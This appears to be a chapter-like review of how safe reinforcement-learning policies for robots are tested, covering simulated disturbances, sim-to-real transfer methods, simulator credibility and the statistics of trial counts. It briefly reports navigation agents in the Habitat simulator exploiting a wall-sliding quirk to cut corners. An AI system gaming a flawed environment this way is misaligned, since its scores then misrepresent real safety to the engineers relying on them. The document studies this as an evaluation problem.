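Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a much larger set of experiments, with 273 disturbances. Methods did not reliably perform best under the type of change they were designed to resist. Methods designed for robustness outperformed standard ones on average, but their advantage shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the most severe. Combined disturbances were worse than any single one, and on two tasks they reduced the strongest methods' scores to less than half of normal.

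Most of these results concern task performance, which can stay high even when safety declines. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, then tested it with friction, masses and delays outside its training range. A policy trained with domain randomization, which varies the simulated physics during training, succeeded 99.6% of the time, about as often as one that also penalised uncertain safety outcomes. The second policy met the safety constraint on its joints in 84% of episodes. The first never met it, probably because its training did not include the constraint.

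### Choosing realistic disturbances

A simulated noise level of 0.10 need not correspond to anything on a real robot. For a laser scanner with a range of 10 metres, even 0.05 would mean a typical error of half a metre, while real scanners are usually accurate to within a few centimetres. The sharp drop in performance of the *CORE-RL* policies therefore doesn't show that ordinary sensor noise would make them fail. The tests of random noise also include no level between zero and 0.05, where the car policies already miss their task in at least half of episodes, so they don't show at what level performance starts to drop.

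The same noise value can also represent different amounts of noise within one study. Uniform sensor noise of 0.05 made PPO fail its task on SafetyCar in 59% of episodes. "Adversarial" noise of 0.06, which should be worse, had no effect on its task success. GS and colleagues probably scaled the uniform noise to each sensor's range but did not scale the adversarial noise.

Disturbances that are the same size on a common scale can still differ in severity. In the *Robust Gymnasium* experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced a simulated runner's return by 84% when applied to its observations and by 34% when applied to its actions. Chen and colleagues found that heavy blur altered a robot's camera images by 13% but cut its performance to a third, while a change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced its performance.

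It is better to base simulated conditions on measurements of the real robot. Chen and colleagues used logs from a real two-armed robot, which showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and an error of 0.020 radians in its commands. They made these values the second of four severity levels, so their simulated tests included both milder and harsher conditions than those in the logs. For robots without such logs, they borrowed ranges from published systems, which is quicker but not always realistic. One borrowed set multiplies the masses of an arm's segments by anything from 0.03 to 32. That range may be useful for training, but its extremes don't describe arms that a factory would install.

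The pattern of an error matters as well as its size. Suppose each reading from a distance sensor has an independent random error of 5 cm. Averaging 25 readings reduces the error to 1 cm. If the sensor is instead misaligned and always reads 5 cm too far, averaging does not reduce the error. A benchmark that adds fresh noise at every step tests only random errors, but a knock to the sensor bracket would cause a constant one. Chen and colleagues' software can hold an offset for a whole episode, weaken a motor gradually, or push the robot at intervals.

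The effect of delay also depends on the machine. Delay hardly affected the *CORE-RL* car, because a car that reacts late only takes a worse path. A simulated one-legged robot in Chen and colleagues' tests lost about two thirds of its score to delays of 8 to 16 milliseconds, because a hopping robot falls over when it reacts late.

The choice of noise level can decide which algorithm wins, as it did for PPO and PPO-Lagrangian on SafetyCar. This weakens one defense of convenient noise levels, that a benchmark only needs to treat all algorithms alike. Another defense, that a harsh test leaves a margin for the unexpected, holds for policies that pass. If a robot copes with errors ten times larger than its sensors produce, an engineer can worry less about those sensors, but a failure at that level shows little about how the robot would behave with realistic errors.

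Finally, calculating an overall failure rate from the rates under different conditions requires an estimate of how often each condition occurs. TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyCar failed in 4.6% of episodes under normal conditions and 83.4% with sensor noise of 0.10. If a robot had sensors that bad for 1% of its working time, its overall failure rate would be 0.99 × 4.6% + 0.01 × 83.4%, or about 5.4%. Roughly one failure in six would come from that 1% of the time. The engineer would have to use maintenance records or trials at the site to estimate how much of the time the sensors are that noisy, or else exclude such conditions from the robot's operational design domain and make it stop when they occur.

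## What happens when policies move to physical robots

Every disturbance in those tests was simulated. A programmed gust of wind or noisy sensor shows how a policy handles changes that someone anticipated and could program. A physical robot also differs from its simulator in ways that nobody programmed. Engineers call the combined difference the sim-to-real gap, and it can push a policy over its cost budget on hardware even if the policy stayed within that budget in simulation.

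### Why simulators and robots differ

Contact is especially hard to simulate. When a wheel hits a kerb, both deform slightly within a few thousandths of a second. Physics engines approximate this, often by letting objects overlap a little and then pushing them apart, so the forces can be wrong even when the motion looks right. Simulators also usually give each surface a single friction value, but friction on a real hospital floor varies with dust, wax and spilled water.

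A basic simulation also pauses while the policy chooses its next action, but the real world keeps moving. In *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024) report that their robot arms took about 40 milliseconds to gather an observation, compute an action and carry it out. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 6 cm in that time.

Simulators often give robots their exact position. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) measured how well a small wheeled robot could locate itself indoors. Estimates from its wheels and motion sensors were off by about 40 cm on average, and estimates from a laser scanner by about 7 cm.

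Even a perfect simulator would go out of date. Temperature and lighting change with the time of day and the season, and parts wear out, as Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

Training makes these errors worse because it keeps whichever behaviour scores best in the simulator. Suppose two routes past an obstacle both have a true cost of 20, but their simulated costs are 15 and 25. The agent learns to take the route with the lower simulated cost, which understates the true cost by 5. If the agent picked a route at random, the two errors would cancel out on average.

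Kadian and colleagues found that agents in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, learned to rely on collisions, which a safety benchmark is supposed to discourage. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, so agents learned to push into walls to cut corners. Because the simulator measured each slide as a straight line, some of their paths came out shorter than the shortest possible route. On the real robot, bump sensors forced a stop at the first contact.

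### SPiDR on a race car and a four-legged robot

The usual remedy is domain randomization, which trains a policy under varied simulated physics in the hope that it will also tolerate real physics. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this keeps two real robots within a cost limit, and compared it with its own method, which adds a penalty for uncertainty.

One robot was a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. The cost assigned to a collision rose with the car's kinetic energy, so a hard crash counted more than a gentle touch. The other was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every time step when any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs might hit each other and make the robot fall.

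As and colleagues trained every policy only in simulation, then ran it five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. They got the same result on the Go1 with a different learning algorithm.

The extra caution did not make the robots noticeably worse at their tasks. On the car it helped, because the policies trained with ordinary domain randomization drove faster and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move to hardware. RAMU, an existing method designed for robustness, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU had trained on a single version of the physics, so this result is little evidence of how it would perform combined with domain randomization.

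Lowering the budget during training would be a simpler precaution. As and colleagues tried this on the car with simulated budgets of 7.5 and zero. Real costs fell but stayed over the limit, partly because the training algorithm couldn't reach zero cost even in simulation. In a separate test between two simulators, they widened the randomized range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit.

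### A bound on the real cost

Domain randomization can fail even when every simulated variant is nearly right. Suppose a robot can choose a bold or a cautious action, and either may lead to an unsafe state that earns reward. In every variant, the bold action leads there 55% of the time and the cautious one 50%. On the real robot, the figures are 60% and 55%. If the safety limit is 55%, the agent learns the bold action in simulation and exceeds the limit on the real robot. Averaging over the variants doesn't help, because they all underestimate how often each action leads to the unsafe state. As and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the error is.

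They also prove a limit on how much worse the real cost can be. In words, the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulator and robot:

C_real ≤ C_sim + (γL / (1 − γ)) × D.

D is the average distance between where the simulated and real robots would end up after one step from the same situation. L is the most that future cost can change per unit of change in the robot's state. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

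Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, a shift of one centimetre can change the discounted count of future violations by at most 0.5, and the simulator is wrong by 0.2 cm per step on average. The real count can then exceed the simulated count by up to 99 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9.9. A robot in violation at every step would have a count of 100, so an average error of 0.2 cm per step could add about a tenth of the maximum.

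D is an average over the situations the policy visits, so an agent can reduce it by avoiding situations that the simulator models badly. But calculating D or L requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulated variants instead. At each training step, it applies the same action in several variants, measures the variance v of the resulting states, and replaces the cost c with c + λv, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In simulated tests of SPiDR, eight variants were enough to keep the cost within budget.

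The safety theorem states that a policy that meets the budget with the penalty included will also meet it on the real robot. It assumes that such a policy exists and that the penalty is at least as large as the true effect of the mismatch. It also assumes that a small change in the robot's state can change future cost only by a limited amount. This is hard to satisfy near obstacles, where a shift of one centimetre can make the car crash, so the limit L may be very large.

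Using disagreement as the penalty also assumes that the real robot behaves much like the average of the simulated variants. If every variant has a hard floor, their predictions of how the robot will move may match and still be wrong on carpet. The method therefore protects best against errors in the properties that its designers chose to randomize.

The hardware results also depend on λ, which As and colleagues tuned on the real robots. They advise starting with a large value and lowering it until the real cost comes close to the limit. They argue that the first run is safe if the starting value is large enough, but an engineer has to know roughly how accurate the simulator is to judge what is large enough. The trials are evidence that the method can work on two machines, but they can't establish a low failure rate, since even ten perfect runs are compatible with a failure rate of one in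 four.

### Approving a new policy with the old one's data

SPiDR's guarantee depends on the simulator. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) removes that dependence for robots that already have a safe policy. Its method, Dejavu, uses recordings of the current policy to estimate a new policy's cost before the new policy controls the robot.

Dejavu estimates a new policy's cost by reweighting recordings of the current policy. Suppose the current policy turns left at a junction half the time, and each left turn has a cost of 1 and each right turn a cost of 0. The new policy would turn left 80% of the time. Dejavu gives each recorded left turn a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and each right turn a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The new policy's average cost is then 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8. The weights multiply over a long run, so they become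 extreme if the two policies differ much. Tangri and Calliess therefore train each new policy to stay close to the current one.

Dejavu then calculates an upper confidence bound on the new policy's average cost and deploys the policy only if the bound is within the limit. It can check the bound repeatedly as data comes in without weakening the guarantee, and it divides a fixed allowance for error among all the tests it will ever run. In the experiments, the probability that any deployed policy would ever exceed the limit was at most 10%. The guarantee holds however bad the simulator is, although policies from a bad simulator need more data to pass, or never pass.

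Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, including a running robot with a speed limit and Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task. Its guarantee held, and it earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR, which needed its penalty tuned for each task. CPO, which learned directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

The "real" environment was a second simulation rather than a physical robot, and the training simulation was a deliberately optimistic version of it. The method used up to ten million steps of data from the target environment. A robot that takes 50 steps a second would need about 56 hours to collect that much, which is feasible for a machine already in use. The method also requires the robot and its surroundings to stay the same between recording and deployment, which is harder to achieve. The guarantee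 covers only average cost, not the worst episodes.

### Adaptation after transfer

Wear and changing surroundings are an argument for letting the policy keep learning on the real robot. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes a policy that receives an estimate of the robot's physics based on real data. If the policy was trained to a budget d, its real cost is at most

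d + L × ε(N),

where ε(N) is the average error of the estimate after N real samples, and L is how much the cost can change per unit of error. The possible overshoot therefore shrinks as the estimate improves. As with SPiDR's bound, L is hard to know in practice.

Josifovski and colleagues go further and retrain the policy itself. A KUKA industrial arm had to reach a target and hold still there without turning any joint past a safety limit. They first trained the policy in simulation, with 20% noise in its observations and joint stiffness that varied a hundredfold. They then continued training on the real arm or on a realistic simulation of it, one target at a time. Each target took 100 episodes of up to ten seconds, or less than 17 minutes of movement.

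Two precautions reduced the risk. The cost limit during adaptation was a tenth of the earlier one, and a penalty discouraged changes to the parts of the network that mattered most to the original policy, so that adaptation wouldn't erase its ability to handle other conditions. Josifovski and colleagues report that the policy adapted to the arm's dynamics without losing its general skills. They also capped the joints at 20 degrees per second, which makes mistakes less dangerous but is slow for an industrial arm.

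A robot that learns on the job is hard to vouch for, because after retraining it runs a different policy from the one that was tested. An operator would need to repeat some of the tests after each update, approve the update with a procedure such as Dejavu's, or limit how far the policy can change.

### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

A simulator can give the wrong number of safety violations for each policy and still rank the policies correctly. To check this, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on hardware and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

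Kadian and colleagues scanned a room in three arrangements of obstacles and built a matching simulation of each. They ran nine navigation policies along the same routes in the real room and in simulation, for 810 runs in total. The rows below differ only in whether the simulated robot slides along walls.

| Simulator setting | Correlation, success rate | Correlation, path efficiency | Pairs of policies ranked in the wrong order |
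|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

With sliding on, nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. Turning sliding off, a change to how the software handled collisions, made the simulator much more informative about real performance. The new figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine policies they report. Another paired study, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), found a similar contrast for robot hands and arms. The correlation with real performance was −0.475 for scores on a standard benchmark and 0.895 for scores in a simulation that matched the real set-up.

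These studies measured how well robots did their tasks. *MANIGUARD* also compared safety, applying the same written rules to real and simulated Franka robot arms in roughly matching scenes. The results agreed only in part, and the paper describes simulation as a "useful, though imperfect" guide to real safety problems. Policies still broke the rules on the real arm, so the broad pattern carried over.

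Violations may be harder to predict than task success because they can depend more on details of contact, such as whether a cup tips when the gripper brushes it.

Some safety scores describe only part of what happens on a real robot. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for navigation and reports that it transferred successfully from simulation to a wheeled Jackal robot. In simulation, its policies reached their goal in 98.3% of runs and had a "safety rate" of 99.1%, the highest of the seven methods compared, although another method had a lower average cost. The safety rate is the share of situations in which, according to a mathematical analysis of the network, no sensor error up to a set size could make the policy choose an action outside its safety margins.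 It doesn't count collisions, and it could stay high even if the real robot responded badly to the policy's commands.

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge, a 2023 competition, came closer to testing a violation score on hardware. Teams wrote software for a robot arm that plays air hockey. Each episode added three penalty points to an entry's total if the arm's mallet left the permitted area, two if a joint went past its position limit, one if a joint moved too fast, and up to two if the software was too slow. An entry with no more than 500 points in the qualifying round counted as "deployable" and ranked above every entry that exceeded that limit. The organisers gave the teams an idealised simulator but scored them on a different one with disturbances and gaps in the puck tracking, which made it harder for teams to exploit the quirks of a single simulator.

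Liu, Günster and colleagues then put the top three entries on real arms, where all three performed considerably worse than in simulation. They also needed hand tuning and an extra layer of safety software, because the 40-millisecond delay could make movements that were reasonable in simulation unsafe. The organisers still say their simulated test "closely predicts" what to expect on real robots, and the entries did play complete games. But only two full games were recorded, and the safety layer was there to stop dangerous movements, so the games can't show how many violations the policies would have committed without it.

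### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Hardware trials are slow, and simulated trials are biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two in a method called SureSim. They run the robot in a small number of real situations, recreate each one in the simulator, and use the differences to correct the average of a much larger set of simulated runs. In its simplest form, the estimate is

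(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ,

where Yᵢ is the real result in situation i, fᵢ is the simulated result in the same situation, n is the number of paired situations, and N is the number of additional simulated ones.

Although SureSim's experiments measure task success, the same calculation works for violations. Suppose a robot touches an obstacle in four of ten real layouts, but in only two of their simulated copies. The simulator then underestimates the violation rate by (4 − 2) / 10 = 0.2. If the robot touches an obstacle in 150 of 1,000 further simulated layouts, a rate of 0.15, the corrected estimate is 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35.

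The precision of this estimate depends on whether the simulator predicts individual layouts correctly. The table compares two simulators that each predict two contacts across the ten layouts.

| Source of the estimate | Layouts with contact in simulation | Layouts with contact in reality | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | – | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Real runs and simulator A | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
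| Real runs and simulator B | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Simulator A is wrong about two layouts, and ten real runs paired with it are about as informative as 15 real runs alone. Simulator B has the same overall contact rate but is wrong about six layouts, so using it is less informative than ignoring it.

Badithela and colleagues saw the same pattern in 60 paired trials with a real arm that picked up toy kitchen items. For a policy whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, the method needed over 25% fewer hardware trials to get an equally precise result. The reduction was over 20% when the correlation was 0.59, and there was none when it was about zero. Adding more than about 5,000 simulations didn't help further, because the 60 pairs limited how well the method could measure the simulator's bias. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate to evaluate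 fine manipulation, with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

The confidence intervals are valid even if the simulator is poor, as long as the paired situations are a random sample of those the robot will face. This makes the approach much safer than trusting the simulator's average. It helps less with rare accidents, because 60 paired trials will most likely include none and so can't show whether the simulator predicts them. The savings may also be smaller for violation rates than for task success if the simulator is worse at predicting violations.

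### How engineers decide whether to trust a simulator

Car makers and medical device companies have long used simulations as evidence of safety. Their regulators and standards bodies have developed procedures, known as credibility assessment, to judge whether a simulation is good enough for a particular decision. The same simulator can therefore be acceptable for choosing between two bumper designs but not for approving a car.

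The process usually starts with verification, which checks that the software solves its own equations correctly. An engineer might halve the simulator's time step and see whether the force of a collision changes. If it does, the result depends on the software settings as well as the physics. Validation then compares the simulation with measurements of the real machine. Suppose the simulator predicts that a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second will stop in 38 cm, but ten measured stops range from 41 to 47 cm. The simulator underestimates the stopping distance by up to 9 cm, so the engineer has to correct the simulated friction or add 9 cm to every safety margin.

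Finally, the engineer states the limits of use. The braking model might be valid for dry vinyl floors, speeds up to 1.5 metres per second and loads up to 20 kg. Passing a simulated test on a wet ramp would then not count as evidence until someone had measured the robot's stops on one.

Some vehicle rules already let manufacturers use simulation as evidence of safety, provided they validate it. UN Regulation No. 140 covers electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Once a manufacturer has tested one car on a track, it may use simulation to show that other versions of the same model comply, but it has to validate the simulation against real tests. EU Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving systems also accepts simulation as part of the evidence, but manufacturers have to document their simulation tools, verify and validate them, estimate the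 remaining uncertainty and state where the tools apply. For medical devices, the American standard ASME V&V 40 calls for more evidence when a decision relies heavily on the simulation or when a wrong decision could do serious harm.

A simulator may match every measured stop and still have a flaw that a learned policy finds in training, as the sliding robots did. Engineers should also compare simulation and reality along the paths that the trained policy takes, and repeat the comparison after retraining. They also need to validate the quantities that the safety claim depends on. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a robot arm can keep placing objects accurately after transfer while exceeding its force limits. A comparison of placement accuracy would not detect the excess force.

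Safety Gym can't pass such an assessment because its Point and Car robots don't model particular machines, so there are no measurements to compare them with. To support a claim about a real robot, someone would have to build and validate a simulation of that robot in its workplace.

### Dangerous cases

The best reason to keep simulating is that some tests are too dangerous to run on hardware. For example, researchers can't ask a child to run in front of a delivery robot a thousand times at slightly different angles. *MANIGUARD* argues for simulating robot arms because physical damage is costly and hard to undo, and because there are too many dangerous situations to cover with real failures. Its evaluation took more than 23,000 runs, nearly all of them simulated. Kadian and colleagues needed six minutes for each real navigation run, and at that rate 23,000 runs would take 2,300 hours. Their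 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated versions took less than a minute. The real runs also needed a person watching and a cap of 40 collisions per run to protect the robot.

Critics can reply that these are also the cases where a simulator is hardest to validate, since nobody has measurements of a child running into the robot. Engineers can partly get around this by validating the pieces separately. They can measure how far away the robot detects a child-sized dummy, how quickly it brakes, and how hard it presses on a force sensor, then use the simulator to combine the measurements in thousands of ways. This still leaves out anything that happens only when the pieces interact, such as a child who sees the robot brake and changes direction.

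A simulated failure also gives engineers a specific scene to test. If the simulated robot hits the child when it approaches from behind a trolley, they can recreate the scene with a dummy at low speed and find out whether the danger is real. If the failure was a quirk of the simulator, they have only spent an afternoon on the test. A false pass gives them no such scene to check, so the error may stay hidden until the robot is working near real children.

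## How many trials a safety claim needs

A false pass in simulation may be discovered only in trials on the physical robot, and researchers usually run few of those. According to *Beyond Binary Success*, tests of robot arms are often limited to 10 to 60 trials. Even if nothing goes wrong in any of them, the true failure rate may still be high enough to matter.

### What a clean record can show

Let p be the probability that a trial ends in failure, meaning the event the claim is about, such as a collision with a person. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that fails in 20% of trials has about a one-in-three chance of completing five trials without a failure, so five clean trials are weak evidence against a 20% failure rate.

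The upper confidence bound is the highest value of p that remains compatible with the clean record. At 95% confidence, it is the value at which such a record would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

Once the number of trials, n, reaches about 30, the bound is close to 3/n. The bound is the highest failure rate that the test hasn't ruled out, not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be far lower.

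The Clopper–Pearson method extends this reasoning to tests in which some trials fail. If k of n trials fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ (n choose j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, with j running from 0 to k.

In 100 trials, one failure gives a bound of 4.7%, two give 6.2% and five give 10.2%. GS and colleagues used this method in *CORE-RL* because the more familiar normal approximation is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures, the approximation gives a margin of error of zero, even after only five trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, also recommends exact intervals, or the similar Wilson interval, for rates near 0 or 1.

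The stated confidence applies to a single test. GS and colleagues tested policies under nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise. If the tests were independent and each used 90% confidence, a policy that just misses the standard in all nine combinations would have about a 61% chance of passing at least one test. GS and colleagues therefore divided the permitted 10% error among the nine tests, which left about 1.1% for each.

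An engineer who uses these formulas also has to choose the number of trials in advance. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one failure. Someone who plans 299 trials, sees one failure and adds another 174 has given the robot two chances to pass. A robot that fails in exactly 1% of trials would pass this test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Millions of hours without a failure

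For machines that work continuously, engineers count failures per hour. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on λ of about 3/T. A machine that can crush a hand may need to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this takes about three million hours without such a failure. One robot running continuously would need 342 years, and a thousand robots would need about four months, provided nobody changed their software or working conditions.

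Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a far stricter requirement of the kind used in aviation, about one failure per billion hours. Testing a system for the three billion hours this would require isn't feasible, so designers might instead run several independently written programs and use the majority output. The calculated failure rate is then tiny, but the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't assume this, and that measuring how often the programs fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

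Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Under a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible, a system that has run for T hours without failure has a probability of T / (T + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After one year without failure, it therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next. For a 99% chance, it would need 99 years without failure. They also considered evidence from good engineering practice and concluded that it could not usually close so large a gap.

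*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, that would take 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

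A learned policy may not have to meet the target alone. If the policy steers towards a person once in 1,000 hours, and a separate protective stop fails once in 1,000 attempts, the robot hits someone about once in a million hours. Engineers could test the policy with about 3,000 hours without a failure, and the stop with about 3,000 attempts without a failure. But multiplying the two rates requires the failures to be independent, as it did for Butler and Finelli's voting programs. Dust that blinds the policy's laser scanner may also blind the scanner that triggers the stop.

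### Episodes, training runs and environments

A benchmark average usually mixes three kinds of variation. A policy does better in some episodes than in others, an algorithm produces different policies from different training seeds (the numbers that set its random choices), and a policy's performance varies between environments. Testing more episodes reduces only the uncertainty about how the tested policy performs in the tested environments.

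For example, imagine an algorithm whose policies differ in average cost with a standard deviation of 8, while the episodes of any one policy vary around its average with a standard deviation of 40. With m training runs and n episodes for each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(8²/m + 40²/(mn)).

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
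| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 2.7 |

With only three training runs, testing a hundred times as many episodes hardly reduces the error. Spreading the original 300 episodes over 30 training runs nearly halves the error, but training 30 policies takes much more computing time.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of how much runs differ. Allowing for this, with three seeds the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 times the standard deviation between runs. It falls to 1.2 times with five seeds and 0.5 times with 20. The rule for clean records applies to seeds too, so if all three training runs produce a safe policy, up to 63% of future runs could still produce an unsafe one. If all 20 of 20 runs are safe, that figure drops to 14%.

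In their study of worst-case episodes, Tetteh and Fleming kept the training runs separate, calculating each statistic for one run at a time and then averaging over the runs. GS and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per task. That is enough for a hospital that buys one policy and never changes it, but not if the supplier retrains the policy for every software update.

*Physical AI* cites guidance for reinforcement learning that recommends confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. The interquartile mean is a sensible summary of return because one extreme result can't distort it, but it is a poor measure of safety on its own because it discards the worst quarter of the runs.

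Safety evaluations should count environments separately from trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, notes that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. A gripper that handles each of five new cups 200 times has completed 1,000 trials, but with only five cups. Likewise, 1,000 trips through one hospital are evidence about that hospital. The 18 constrained environments in Safety Gym are not a random sample of workplaces, so an average over them can't be extended to workplaces in general.

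Trials can also affect each other. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for industrial robots, each job starts from whatever state the previous jobs left behind, so statistics should be calculated over runs. If a robot completes ten runs of 50 jobs without a failure, treating all 500 jobs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the chance of failure per job, while treating only the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that a run contains a failure. *Physical AI* adds that physical trials may be linked because they share an operator or a set-up.

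### Blinded and paired trials

Many robot studies compare two policies rather than establish an absolute failure rate, but even a comparison takes more trials than most researchers run. *Physical AI* warns that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ only by chance. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 36% to 81% and 46% to 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a researcher would need about 356 trials of each policy.

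*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, runs ten episodes per task, so its margin of error for a single task is about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about individual tasks, which reduces the margin to about 10 points.

People can bias a physical test without meaning to. An operator who knows which policy is running might place a cup slightly closer to the gripper or press the emergency stop sooner. If all the trials of one policy come first, a worn gripper or fading daylight may put the other at a disadvantage. Blinding the operator and shuffling the order of the trials deal with these problems. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data on physical robots, describes blinded tests with success criteria fixed beforehand and both policies starting from the same set of positions.

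Matched starts also make small samples more informative. Suppose two policies are tested from the same 50 starting positions. Both succeed from 30 and neither succeeds from eight. Policy A alone succeeds from ten, and policy B alone from two. Only the last 12 positions distinguish the policies. McNemar's exact test, which *Mulligan* uses, shows that if the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. An analysis that ignored the pairing would compare 40 successes with 32 and find no significant difference at the 5% level.

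A well-designed evaluation can still be poorly reported. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes RoboArena, a project with hundreds of double-blind comparisons and thousands of trials across seven institutions. The project published neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The Colosseum, another evaluation, covered hundreds of test sets but used one training seed and one evaluation seed for each baseline.

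### Stopping early without cheating

Hardware trials are expensive, so researchers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But if they ran an ordinary significance test after every trial and stopped at the first significant result, they would make too many false discoveries. Sequential tests control the error rate even with repeated checks.

*Beyond Binary Success* describes one called N-SCORE. It starts with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the score by

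1 + ξ × (r_new − r_old),

where r_new and r_old are the two policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the method chooses before seeing them. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. A researcher can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20 and declare the new policy better, with at most a 5% chance of a false discovery. With a fixed stake of 0.5, every trial that only the new policy passes multiplies the score by 1.5, so eight such trials are enough if the old policy never wins one.

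N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size, on data that included more than 4,500 hardware trials. Part of the reduction came from partial credit, which distinguishes a robot that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves. A success-or-failure score gives both zero. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish from success and failure alone, and 18 with a continuous score.

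Safety researchers could grade peak force or clearance in the same way. But the test compares averages, and a policy that touches people more gently on most trips could still crush someone's hand more often. Graded scores reduce the number of trials needed because they draw on common events, so they help less when the main concern is a rare event.

The same idea can support an absolute claim. To show a failure rate below 1%, an engineer could multiply the score by 0.998/0.99 after each clean trial and by 0.2 after each failure. The score reaches 20 after 373 clean trials, and each failure adds about 200 more. A fixed test needs only 299 clean trials, but the engineer cannot validly continue it after an unexpected failure.

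### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Simulators can run far more trials than hardware, but most of those trials are wasted when failures are rare. Importance sampling reduces this waste by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for the change.

In a simulated corridor, a pedestrian steps in front of a delivery robot in one trip out of 1,000, and the robot hits the pedestrian in 10% of those cases. The true collision probability is therefore one in 10,000 per trip. If we run 10,000 ordinary simulations, there is a 37% chance that we see no collisions.

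The engineer instead makes the pedestrian step out in half of the trips. Each of those trips receives a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, because it is 500 times as common as it should be. If 50 of 1,000 trips end in a collision with a pedestrian who stepped out, the estimate is

(50 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.0001,

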